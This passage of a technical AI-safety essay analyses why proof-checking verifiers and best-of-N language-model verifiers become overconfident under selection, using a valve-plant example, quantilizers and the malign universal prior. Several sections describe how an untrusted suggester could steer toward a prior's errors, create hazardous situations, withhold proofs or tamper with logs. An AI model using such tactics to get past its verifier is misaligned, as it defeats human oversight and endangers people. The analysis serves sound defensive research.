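E[U(*s*(*o*)) | *o*] = V(*s*(*o*))

Once *o* is fixed, *s*(*o*) is one particular action, and V gives the right average utility for every action. This holds whether the rule picks the highest proved value out of a million or the first one that beats the fallback. It also holds if the rule tosses coins, as long as the coins carry no information about the world. Among the cases where the rule returns action *a* with proved value *v*, the average utility is *v* for each possible *o*. It is therefore *v* for the whole group, as calibration of a proved value requires.

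The result is compatible with the optimizer's curse because the two assume different things about the estimates. Smith and Winkler assume unbiased estimates, which average to the true value for any given true value. Under a correct prior, the true values average to the expectation for any given expectation. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) illustrates the difference with an example from the statistician Stephen Senn. The true effects of a class of drugs have mean 0 and variance 1, and each drug's trial adds noise with variance 4. A drug with a trial result of 5 then has an expected effect of only 1, because most of that result is probably noise. The expected effect is 1 whether someone chose the drug before the trial or because it had the best result.

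Dawid argued in 1994, in a passage quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), that a Bayesian's probabilities need no adjustment for selection because they already take account of all the data. He found the contrast with standard statistics, which does adjust, somewhat paradoxical.

The argument fails if the suggester selects on evidence that the proof leaves out. Suppose half of all batches of valves are flawed. In a sound batch, no valve bursts, and each valve has a 90% chance of a clean ultrasound scan. In a flawed batch, each opening has a 20% chance of causing a burst, and each valve has a 10% chance of a clean scan. The prior contains exactly these numbers. After one clean scan, the batch has a 10% chance of being flawed, so the chance of a burst is 2% and opening the valve has a proved value of 0.98. Among all valves with clean scans, 2% of openings cause a burst, so the prior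 is calibrated.

Now the suggester scans ten valves from one batch and submits a valve with a clean scan if it finds one, without mentioning the other nine. In a sound batch it almost always finds one. In a flawed batch it finds one 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. Flawed batches therefore supply 39% of the valves it submits, and about 8% of all the valves it submits burst. Each submitted valve has a proved value of 0.98 but an actual value of 0.92, which is less than the 0.95 for leaving the valve shut.

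The proof would be right again if it used all ten scans. A flawed batch typically has one clean scan and a sound batch has nine, so the full set would distinguish them almost perfectly. Accounting for how the suggester chose the scan would also be enough, and would lower the proved value to 0.92. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias in a similar way, as the change in an option's expected value when someone who knew only that option's result learns that it was the highest. If the expected value already takes every result into account, learning this doesn't change it.

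### How the prior's errors get through

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probability distributions. Suppose the analyst's prior says that option values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, when all three options are really worth 0. Under this prior, the errors in the estimates appear small compared with the differences between options, so the analyst shrinks each estimate by only 1%. The average disappointment is then 0.84, nearly as large as without a prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1 it would be 0.42, and with 0.1 it would be less than 0.01.

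A proof that the winner has the stated expected utility is valid under all three of these priors. An action's proved value equals its true expected utility given the evidence, plus the prior's error about that action. A search for the highest proved value therefore favours actions that the prior greatly overestimates, as well as actions with high true expected utility. The proof rules out mistakes in the calculation, so any overstatement comes from the prior or from evidence omitted from the proof.

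Suppose that each bad proposal has an independent 1% chance of being one that the prior wrongly favours. A suggester that tries *N* bad proposals then finds at least one that passes with probability

1 − 0.99^*N*

If the prior has an independent 1% chance of favouring each bad proposal, the chance that it favours at least one is 10% for ten bad proposals, 63% for a hundred and 99.3% for five hundred. To keep this chance below 5%, the prior would have to favour fewer than about one bad proposal in 2,000 when there are a hundred, and one in 20 million when there are a million. The verifier receives only the proposal that the suggester submits, and the proof is equally valid whether that was the first attempt or the millionth.

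As with the valve test at 1,000 plants, most of the proposals that pass can be bad if good ones are rare. If one proposal in a thousand is good and it passes, about ten bad ones will pass with it. If half the proposals were good, only 1% of those that pass would be bad. Good proposals are rare on hard problems, so requiring proof protects least where people most want a capable suggester.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much a few wrong verdicts reduce accuracy in such a search. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions, and a verifier's verdicts determined which answer to return. With perfect verdicts, the returned answer was right 77% of the time. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered this to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. Without selection, accuracy was about 21%. If only one of the 32 answers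 is right, reversing 10% of the verdicts lets about three wrong answers pass, which helps explain the steep fall in accuracy.

The verifier could require a larger margin over the fallback, but whether this helps depends on the prior's errors. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proposals' true values also have a standard deviation of 1 and are on average 3 below the fallback's. Then a proposal with a proved advantage of *x* has a true advantage of (*x* − 3)/2 on average. A proposal with a proved advantage of 1 is on average worse than the fallback by 1, so the verifier should require a proved advantage of at least 3. But if the prior is nearly always right and occasionally omits a way for the pipes to burst, a bad valve can have the same proved value of 0.999 as a good one, and no margin will separate them.

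A perfect verifier does not remove the problem either. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that may act alone only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold. If the true chance of success on a task is below the threshold, every answer that reaches it is overconfident. The paper proves that picking the highest-scoring of *N* answers never reduces the average squared overstatement among the answers that reach the threshold, and usually increases it. The proof assumes that, among these answers, the verifier never scores a less confident one above a more confident one. For example, if the true chance is 0.6 and stated confidence ranges up to 0.95, then with enough candidates a verifier that ranks answers exactly by confidence will return answers that overstate the chance by nearly 0.35.

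### Measurements on AI verifiers

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to write many answers and another, the verifier, to estimate the probability that each answer is right. The system then returns the answer with the highest estimate, a method called best-of-*N*. Verifiers produce no proofs, but their probabilities, like a prior's, may be calibrated for individual answers and still be miscalibrated for the answer the system returns.

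Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StartLux-Decision* on arithmetic and reasoning problems with known answers. When their nine-billion-parameter verifier gave single answers a probability of 80–90%, the answers were right 92% of the time, so the verifier was slightly too cautious. When it picked the best of 32 answers and gave that answer a probability in the same range, it was right only 78% of the time.

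The researchers then calibrated the probabilities of many verifiers on single answers and had each verifier choose among 16 candidates. The probabilities for the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a verifier. The overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

Three of the nine verifiers were the developers' own models, including the one the 92% and 78% figures come from. Two were decision models from other developers, and four were general chat models. The developers had little to gain from showing that their own verifier becomes overconfident, although they do propose a remedy. Nearly all the pairings showed the effect, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to their models.

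The optimizer's curse is part of the explanation, because the verifier's probability for the winning answer is often too high by chance. Zhuang and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the problem. If the best of 32 answers gets only 85%, the other 31 all scored lower, so the problem is probably hard. They grouped answers with a probability of 80–90% by the average score of the competing answers. In the group with the lowest average, 76% of the answers were right, compared with 93% in the middle group and 98% in the highest. The verifier's probability for a single answer did not take the competing answers' scores into account.

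Selection also invalidated guarantees about error rates. Zhuang and colleagues chose acceptance thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted single answers below 5%, with 95% confidence. When they applied the same thresholds to the best of 16 answers, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. When their own three models picked the best of 32 answers on unfamiliar problems, the error rate was between 7.6% and 10.1%.

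Balaji ran a separate experiment on the certificates that limit errors among accepted mathematics solutions. Two small models wrote at least 32 solutions to each problem, one for 149 problems and the other for 243. Balaji set the acceptance threshold using single solutions to half of the problems. On the other half, Balaji used a score to pick the best of *n* solutions, with *n* from 1 to 32, and used the threshold to decide whether to accept it. Balaji repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the problems.

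The table shows the error rate among accepted solutions as a multiple of the target, for the four combinations of model and score that produced certificates often enough to measure. One score used the model's confidence in the words it wrote, and the other used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

| Model and score | Share of divisions with a certificate | Single solutions | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
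|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In the first row the target error rate was 10%, so about 15% of the accepted best-of-32 solutions were wrong. The probe in the last row stayed below its target error rate because selection improved the solutions faster than it exploited the probe's mistakes. These figures come from two models and few certificates, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

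An operator might not notice the effect, because the 10% allowance for wrong certificates again applies to all attempts, including those that produce no certificate. The error rate exceeded its target in at most 5.6% of all divisions. The certificate also did not show when further search became harmful. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the selected solutions were most accurate when chosen from two candidates, and about three percentage points less accurate when chosen from 32.

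An experiment with robots comes closer to the case of an agent whose world model is wrong. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier predicts the results of candidate actions and scores them for safety and for progress on the task. The researchers gave it a faulty model in which the robot responds too strongly to commands. When the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, the share of episodes completed safely fell from 82% to 70%, and the share with safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each setting had 50 episodes, so the fall in safe completions amounts to only six episodes. But the experiment shows that a larger search can lead to worse behaviour as well as overconfidence.

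### Calibrating on what the selection returns

One remedy, suggested by the batch of valves, is to make the stated probability account for how the suggester chose the proposal. Zhuang and colleagues prove a version of the immunity theorem for verifiers. If a probability is right given all the information that determines which answer the system returns, it stays right after selection. Since no real verifier meets this condition exactly, they approximate it from data in three steps.

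1. Run the whole selection rule on problems with known answers, and keep only the answers it returns.
2. Record each returned answer's stated probability, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates.
3. Fit a formula that predicts from these figures how often the returned answer is right, and report its prediction instead of the verifier's original probability.

The verifier doesn't change. On problem sets the models had not seen in training, ordinary calibration left best-of-*N* answers overconfident by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points. After the correction, stated probabilities ranged from 1.2 points below accuracy to 0.3 points above it. The researchers also corrected systems that send uncertain questions to a slower or larger model, which is another kind of selection. Across all 184 settings, the largest gap between stated probability and accuracy fell from 20.5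 points to 2.7 after the correction.

Acceptance thresholds also need to be set using selected answers. When Zhuang and colleagues did this, the error rate was at most 5% in all 67 pairings. But the corrected thresholds can reject nearly everything. In one test of their smallest reasoning model on difficult questions in Chinese, more than a quarter of the answers that the ordinary threshold accepted after extra reasoning were wrong, while the corrected threshold rejected every answer given after extra reasoning.

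Balaji found a similar loss. Using selected solutions to set the threshold made the certificate valid again, but with 32 candidates it accepted at most 0.5% of solutions in three of the four combinations. The exception was again the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where selection had reduced the error rate to 12%, below the target of 16%, and the share of solutions accepted rose from 9% to 22%. Rejecting nearly every proposal is acceptable for an agent with a safe fallback, but it leaves little reason to have a suggester.

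In the robot experiment, the researchers reweighted the safety and task scores, choosing the weights that worked best under the correct model of the robot's movements. With these weights, safe completions rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75. Fitting the weights requires a trustworthy source of outcomes, which the owner of a new valve may not have.

The correction also transfers imperfectly. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted it on one collection of problems and applied it to unfamiliar ones, the selected answers were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points. They warn that a change in the answering model, the kind of task or the number of candidates may require new calibration. The plant's owner would therefore need a record of valves that the same suggester had picked from about the same number of candidates. Fifty-nine clean openings of ordinary valves are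 weak evidence about a valve selected from a million designs, and a record of valves selected that way becomes outdated when a faster suggester searches through a billion. An error of 6.1 points, or 0.061, in the chance that the pipes hold would be larger than the 0.049 advantage that opening the original valve seemed to have over leaving it shut.

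## A suggester that steers toward the prior's errors

A suggester that searches only for high proved values encounters the prior's errors by accident, but an untrusted one may search for them deliberately or bring about situations in which the prior is wrong.

Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.003 that opening the valve causes a burst, whatever the situation. In 99% of the situations that came up during testing, the true chance is zero, and in the other 1% it is 0.30, so overall 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 of openings cause a burst. The prior is calibrated even conditional on the forecast, because it only ever gives one probability, which matches the frequency. But if the suggester always brings about a situation where the chance is 0.30, the verifier still accepts a proof that opening the valve is worth 0.997, when it is really worth 0.70 and keeping the valve shut would have been worth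 0.95.

The constant forecast that ignored frost had the same flaw, but how often frost occurred depended on the weather. This suggester needs to control only the situation, while the opponent who makes it snow controls the outcome.

### How much steering a tested prior can withstand

Let P(*s*) be the share of test openings that took place in situation *s*, and Q(*s*) the share once the suggester is at work. Suppose no situation becomes more than *k* times as likely as it was in testing, so that Q(*s*) ≤ *k* P(*s*) for every *s*. Let *d*(*s*) be the amount by which the proved value exceeds the real one in situation *s*, or zero if the proved value is too low. Since *d*(*s*) is never negative,

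Σ Q(*s*) *d*(*s*) ≤ *k* Σ P(*s*) *d*(*s*)

The left side is the average overstatement under the suggester, and the right side is *k* times the average overstatement in testing. The suggester therefore increases the average overstatement at most *k*-fold.

Situations in which the prior is too pessimistic have to count as zero. In the example, the prior overstates the value of opening by 0.297 in 1% of situations and understates it by 0.003 in the rest, so the errors average to zero. If they could offset each other in the bound, the tested average would also be zero, and the bound would imply no shortfall for any *k*.

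The inequality also holds with the true chance of a burst in place of *d*(*s*), so steering can raise the burst rate at most *k*-fold. This rule is more convenient for the owner.

| *k* | Largest share of bad situations | Burst rate | Real value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 16.7 | one in six | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | all | 0.30 | 0.70 |

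With *k* = 10, opening the valve is still better than leaving it shut. Opening becomes worse once more than one in six openings happen in a bad situation.

To apply the rule, the owner needs to know the tested burst rate and *k*, but not which situations are bad. Allowing for steering takes a longer record, though. Fifty-nine clean openings support a burst rate below 0.05, which is enough only if the suggester doesn't steer at all. For *k* = 10, the owner has to rule out a rate of 0.005, which takes 598 clean openings, and for *k* = 100 it takes about 5,990. No record is long enough for a situation that never came up in testing, because P(*s*) is then zero and no finite *k* covers it.

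### Picking a situation and creating one

A suggester can change the mix of situations in which the agent opens the valve without touching the plant. On ordinary mornings it returns an error, so the agent leaves the valve shut, and on bad mornings it submits a proof. The agent therefore opens the valve only on bad mornings, and *k* is 100. But only one morning in a hundred is bad, so the agent averages 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.9475 over all mornings, only 0.0025 less than if it never opened the valve. The plant has about one burst a year, the same as if the agent opened the valve every morning.

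It is much worse if the suggester creates the situation. Suppose it proposes one evening to leave water standing in the line, and the water freezes overnight. The prior assigns a burst the same probability, 0.003, with or without ice, so the evening's proof is as valid as the next morning's. The verifier checks each proof separately and accepts both. If the suggester does this every day, the agent averages 0.70 and the plant has about 110 bursts a year.

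The difference matters less when an accident is irreversible. A suggester that steers toward destroying the tank has to succeed only once, so it can wait for a bad morning, which will come within a few months.

An agent can also change the situation by changing itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat self-modification as an ordinary action, since an action in their model fixes both what the agent does to the world and the internal state it is left in. If action *a* leaves the agent with a new policy π′, they assume that the theory *T* proves

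EU(*o*, *a*) = P′(∗) × EU′∗ + Σ P′(*o*′) × EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′))

The sum covers the observations *o*′ that the agent might make next, each with its probability and the expected utility of the new policy's response. The first term covers cases where the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that the agent can no longer be described as observing and then acting. For example, a flood in the control room might damage the computer running the verifier. P′(∗) is the probability of such a breakdown, and EU′∗ is a single number for the expected utility in all such cases.

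Both numbers come from the builders' model. Suppose a software update is worth 0.98 if the boundary holds and 0 if it fails, and the model puts the chance of failure at 0.001. The update then has a proved value of 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.979. If the true chance of failure is 0.10, the update is worth only 0.882, and if the chance is above about 0.03, the update is worse than the fallback. An error here is also harder to contain than an error about pipes, because no later proof requirement limits the damage once the verifier has stopped working. This sort of breakdown may never have happened to such an agent, so the only evidence for P′(∗) is the indirect kind available for novel events.

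### What the suggester has to know

To steer toward bad situations on purpose, a suggester needs information about them that the prior lacks. Without it, the share of bad situations stays at about 1%, whatever the suggester intends.

Weak information isn't enough in this example. Suppose a faint smell is present in 90% of bad situations and 10% of good ones, and the suggester proposes opening the valve only when the smell is present. Bad situations then make up 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, of openings, and opening is still worth 0.975. To push the share above one in six, the suggester needs a cue that is about 20 times as common in bad situations as in good ones. A prior that correctly accounted for the same cue would give a higher probability of a burst whenever the cue was present, and the proof would fail when it should.

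Strong information can be easy to get, though. In the example, every burst happens in a bad situation, so a single burst shows that the situation was bad. A suggester that recreates whatever preceded the burst will find the prior's error, even if it doesn't understand pipes.

A suggester can steer toward the prior's errors without intending harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes simulated creatures trained to swim or walk, some of which moved by drawing energy from errors in how the simulator computed collisions. The training rewarded speed, and exploiting these errors was one way to gain it. The 2026 experiments with learned verifiers and with a robot's faulty model also support this, since the systems became more overconfident or less safe as they searched more candidates. Training a suggester on real outcomes would reward this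 habit less than training it on whether its proofs pass.

The proof requirement still blocks many harmful actions. If the prior gives a burst a probability of 0.30 when there is ice in the line, no suggester can prove that opening the frozen valve beats leaving it shut. A harmful action gets through only where the prior overstates its value by more than the margin over the fallback, which is 0.047 in the example. So if the prior overstates the value of opening by at most 0.047 in every situation, and leaving the valve shut is certain to be worth 0.95, steering cannot make opening the worse choice, whatever the value of *k*.

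That is a condition on the worst case, so a record of averages can't establish it. A cautious physical model might establish it within a known range of pressures and temperatures, because it can put an upper limit on the error in every situation in that range. Outside that range, the owner has to limit how much the suggester can steer.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which caps *k*. An ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, whereas a quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, picks at random from the best few percent of the actions in some base distribution.

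1. Start from a base distribution over actions, for example the things an experienced operator might do, weighted by how likely the operator is to do them.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top tenth.
4. Choose among the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The kept actions had a total probability of *q* and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. The others drop to zero. (If one action straddles the cutoff, it becomes less than 1/*q* times as likely.) No action is therefore more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If every action *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is zero or more, then

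Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ P(*a*) *c*(*a*)

This is the earlier bound with *k* = 1/*q*. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that samples from the top hundredth has at most 100 times.

Suppose operators would open the valve in 1,000 situations, and 10 of those openings are bad. Someone ranks the openings and picks one at random from the top 100. At worst, all 10 bad openings are in the top 100, so the chance of picking a bad one is 10%. In that case, opening is worth 0.97, however the ranking was made.

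A quantilizer achieves the highest stated utility possible under a given cap on *k*, because it moves as much probability as the cap allows onto the highest-ranked actions. The cap is necessary if hidden costs can be large. In a companion post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey explains that an adversary can defeat any strategy that puts much more weight on some action than the base distribution does, by loading all the hidden cost onto that action. For example, if the average hidden cost is 0.003 and operators take a certain action one time in 10,000, that action alone could have a hidden cost of 30. An optimiser that always takes it incurs 30 each time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most one time in 1,000, so it incurs at most 0.03 on average. Agents that maximise a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour have the same problem as the optimiser, because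 they tend to settle on a single action.

Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to actions that may turn out better than their stated value by up to some amount *c*. If stated values are right on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer falls short of them by at most (1/*q* − 1) × *c* on average. At the plant, opening is never more than 0.003 better than proved, so *c* = 0.003. With *q* = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 9 × 0.003 = 0.027, which gives a value of at least 0.97, the same figure as in the table. If there is no limit on how much better or worse than stated an action can be, the guarantee fails, because huge hidden gains from some actions could offset huge hidden losses from others in the average. Only exact imitation of the base distribution then remains safe.

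Carey also tried the method on three simple simulated tasks, each with a stated goal that differed from the real one. Pure optimisers exploited the difference every time. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, a task for which the theory gives no guarantee, and did somewhat worse on the other two. These results modestly support the method, though the quantilizers were small networks that only approximated the ideal.

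### What the cap costs

A quantilizer can't reliably find an action that the base distribution makes very unlikely unless *q* is also very small. If operators would think of an excellent new valve setting one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose it at most one time in 100,000. Yet a suggester is most useful when operators are unlikely to think of the solution themselves. Making the one-in-a-million action certain requires a *q* of about one in a million, and the cap then allows a million times as much harm as the base distribution would cause. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar objection to applying the method to AI systems trained to imitate people, and concludes that it provides little optimisation and has large drawbacks.

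The low probability of strange actions is also what makes a quantilizer attractive. Critics object that any agent that settles for good enough might build an unrestrained optimiser to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution gives handing over control a very low probability. If operators would do it one time in a million, the cap again limits the quantilizer's chance of doing it to one in 100,000.

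The cap also weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a dangerous situation takes three unusual steps, each of which an operator would take one time in ten, so operators bring it about one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can take each of those steps every time, so it may bring the situation about with certainty, a thousandfold increase. With *n* separate choices, the increase can be up to 1/*q*^*n*. Quantilizing over whole plans instead of single steps restores the cap, but it also limits the agent to one tenfold improvement for the entire plan.

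In the suggester-verifier design, trusted code would have to draw the candidates from the base distribution and make the final random choice, but the suggester would still write the proofs and could withhold some. Suppose the code draws 1,000 openings and the suggester supplies proofs only for the 10 bad ones. If the code chooses among the proved openings, it always picks a bad one. The code could instead reserve 100 places for proved openings and give every unfilled place to the fallback. The chance of a bad opening is then 10% again, but the agent averages 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925, less than the fallback's 0.95. The cap holds, but the agent does worse than it would without a suggester, because the suggester withheld the proofs for all the good openings that would have made up for the bad ones.

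Above all, the base distribution has to be safe already. The bound on harm is relative to the base, so if operators cause a disaster one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may cause one in a hundred. In practice the base would probably be a model trained to imitate operators, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that the guarantee relative to normal human behaviour no longer holds if the model's actions aren't human-like. The model might also imitate agents that are more capable or less well-meaning than people. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

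Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply the idea to an agent that chooses which situation to stay in. In some situations, which they call corrupt, the agent observes the wrong reward. Their agent explores until it has visited every situation, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. If 200 of 1,000 situations pass the threshold and only 10 are corrupt, the chance of ending up in a corrupt one is at most 5%, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward might go to one every time. They also show that two common ways of adding randomness to an agent's choices come with no comparable guarantee. But their agent has to visit every situation first, including the bad ones, and an owner who can't survive the first burst can't allow that.

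### Checking for unfamiliar situations

Instead of restricting how the agent chooses, the verifier could compare the current situation with the test record and take the fallback action if nothing in the record resembles it. This removes the situations for which P(*s*) is zero. It does not remove familiar situations, and the *k*-fold bound shows how much protection the check gives against those.

Suppose the check sorts situations into kinds and rejects every kind that made up less than 1% of test openings. A suggester can still bring about one accepted kind every time, so *k* can be as high as 100. In the example, the bad situations made up exactly 1% of the tests, so they pass the check, and opening is then worth 0.70. A threshold of 10% would cap *k* at 10, but at most ten kinds could then pass, and the agent would leave the valve shut in all the others. The threshold plays the same role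 as *q* in a quantilizer. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the two extremes of this trade-off. A decision-maker can be safe by ignoring predictions and never acting, or can exploit predictions aggressively and accept a significant probability of bad outcomes.

Counting across mornings works better than judging each morning alone. If a kind of situation made up 1% of test openings, the verifier could let it make up at most 100 of the next 1,000, and take the fallback action after that. This enforces *k* = 10 over the 1,000 openings. But the suggester may use up its allowance at the start. A hundred bad openings in a row would cause about 30 bursts before the limit applied, and the suggester need not follow them with 900 good ones. A limit on frequency also gives no protection against a single irreversible action.

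Both checks depend on what the sensors record. Suppose a hairline crack makes a situation bad, and no sensor detects cracks. Every recorded kind of situation includes some with cracked pipes, and a suggester that knows which ones can choose one every morning without changing the mix of recorded kinds. The measured increase is never greater than the true one, because it averages over all the situations within a kind. In this example, the measured *k* is 1 and the true *k* is 100. A suggester able to tamper with the plant's log could also hide the bursts.

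The owner might also correct the probabilities as outcomes come in. *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) describes a method that does this even when an adversary chooses the data. After each forecast, the method uses the true outcome to update a correction that it applies to later forecasts. In the long run, the corrected forecasts are calibrated to within a chosen tolerance and, by the paper's measure, are nearly as accurate as the originals or better. On four ordinary data sets, the correction reduced calibration error by 65% to 79%.

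The guarantee covers an average over many rounds, so the early rounds may still go badly. One simple correction replaces the prior's 0.003 with the overall frequency of bursts so far. If the suggester starts to steer after the plant has logged 10,000 openings with 30 bursts, that frequency reaches 0.05 only after another 1,880 openings and about 564 more bursts. A correction that gave more weight to recent openings would react sooner, but it would still need some bursts first.

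### Misleading hypotheses inside a universal prior

The errors in the prior discussed so far were accidental, and the suggester exploited them. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a prior could also contain errors that someone had put there on purpose. His argument concerns Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs, however long they take to run.

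Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Very short programs can produce universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that their universe has a short program and therefore some weight in the universal prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could look for people who use the prior to make important decisions, and arrange for some easily read part of their universe to display what those people are about to observe. They would display correct predictions until a decision that mattered to them, and then display a false one.

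Such a program has to compete with an honest one, which must describe our universe and also pick out the sensor whose data the agent is predicting, and that second part may be long. The simulators would target only sensors that feed important decisions made with the prior, so their program gets much of this information without stating it. Xu guesses that a universe able to produce such beings takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. The information that singles out one important decision might take a million bytes.

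At the plant, suppose an honest and a misleading hypothesis share all the weight and have predicted every past observation equally well, so the evidence hasn't changed their relative weights. The honest one puts the chance of a burst when the valve opens tomorrow at 0.30, which is correct, and the misleading one puts it at zero. The prior's probability of a burst falls to 0.05, low enough for a proof, when the misleading hypothesis has five times the weight of the honest one. Under the universal prior, it has that much weight if its program is 2.3 bits shorter. Less weight is needed to block a good action. If the pipes are sure to hold, a hypothesis that predicts a certain burst needs only slightly more than 5% of the weight to keep the valve shut.

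The bound on the universal prior's total error is no protection, because it doesn't limit when the errors occur. Giving 0.05 instead of 0.30 is a squared error of 0.0625, and the bound for a true hypothesis of only 20 bits is about 14, which leaves room for more than 200 such errors. The outcome also doesn't always arrive in time to help. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where people ask for a prediction of what someone will write after a year's thought in a sealed room, and act on the answer.

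One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then lies must be longer than one that is honest throughout. Xu answers that the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the beings that evolve there decide to lie. Another objection is that different civilisations would want different things, so their influence would cancel. It might, but a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single universe could dominate any given decision.

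Michael Cohen raised a harder problem, which he and Christiano debated under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The rule that turns events in a simulated universe into predictions is not part of that universe, so its inhabitants can't observe it. In Cohen's example there are 3^80 possible rules, and nothing the inhabitants see makes one more likely than another, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano accepts that most rules would be beyond their control. But he argues that the honest hypothesis needs an equally arbitrary rule to read off one camera on Earth, and that a civilisation could write its message in many conspicuous places at once, such as the most energetic events in its universe. He thinks many more of the possible rules would pick up one of those messages than would pick up the camera. He and Cohen disagree about how to count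 the rules, and neither has counted them.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that beings inside a program can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it, because it is uncomputable and so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence the approximation, because it would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. One commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require reproducing it, just as an expert on a government panel can guess what will win the government's trust without simulating the government.

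Wyeth (2025) once dismissed the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he now sees no obvious logical flaw in it. Nothing in the universal prior implies that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its connection to a robot's sensors is therefore unexpected, and a universe full of beings who care about decision-makers provides a simple explanation. Wyeth still lists conditions that such a universe would have to meet, including being simple, producing life fairly early, having a great deal of spare computing power, and containing beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

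A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests limiting the prior to programs below a certain length and running time, which makes it computable and keeps a similar bound on total error. But as another commenter replied, a hypothesis could still make a false prediction only when it is most useful.

The mechanism requires only a hypothesis that fits the record as well as the truth does but is wrong in the situation that matters, so an owner can leave the question about other universes open. Suppose the suggester can propose models of the pipes, and the builders weight each model by its brevity and its fit to the log. The suggester could write a short model that matches all 10,000 logged openings and gives a zero chance of a burst in the one situation it intends to create. The log contains no opening in that situation, so it provides no evidence against the model. To prevent this, the builders have to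 choose the hypotheses and their weights without the suggester's help.

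## Proving the bound for every plausible prior

If the builders can't tell which of several priors is right, they can put them all in a set and have the verifier demand a proof that covers every one. The sentence to prove is then

EU_P(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU_P(*o*, *f*) for every prior P in the set

where EU_P is the expected utility under P. The proposed action has to be at least as good as the fallback even under the prior that is least favourable to it.

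Suppose the builders agree only that the chance of a burst is between 0 and 0.04. Opening the valve is then worth at least 0.96, which is more than the 0.95 for leaving it shut, so the suggester can prove that opening is better for every prior in the range. If the range extends to 0.08, the worst case falls to 0.92 and the agent takes the fallback action, even though opening is better whenever the chance of a burst is below 0.05.

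If the set of priors contains the true distribution, the lowest expected utility across the set is never higher than the true expected utility, for any action in any situation. A suggester can't push this lower bound above the true value, even by searching a million proposals for the highest bound or by steering which situations arise. For example, if even one prior in the set assigns a 0.30 probability to a burst when there is ice in the line, nobody can prove that opening the frozen valve is worthwhile. But the bound blocks that action only if the builders thought to include such a prior.

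When the fallback's value is uncertain too, it matters how the verifier compares the two actions. Suppose the set has two priors.

| Prior | Opening | Staying shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure builds up behind a shut valve | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pressure stays normal | 0.96 | 0.99 |

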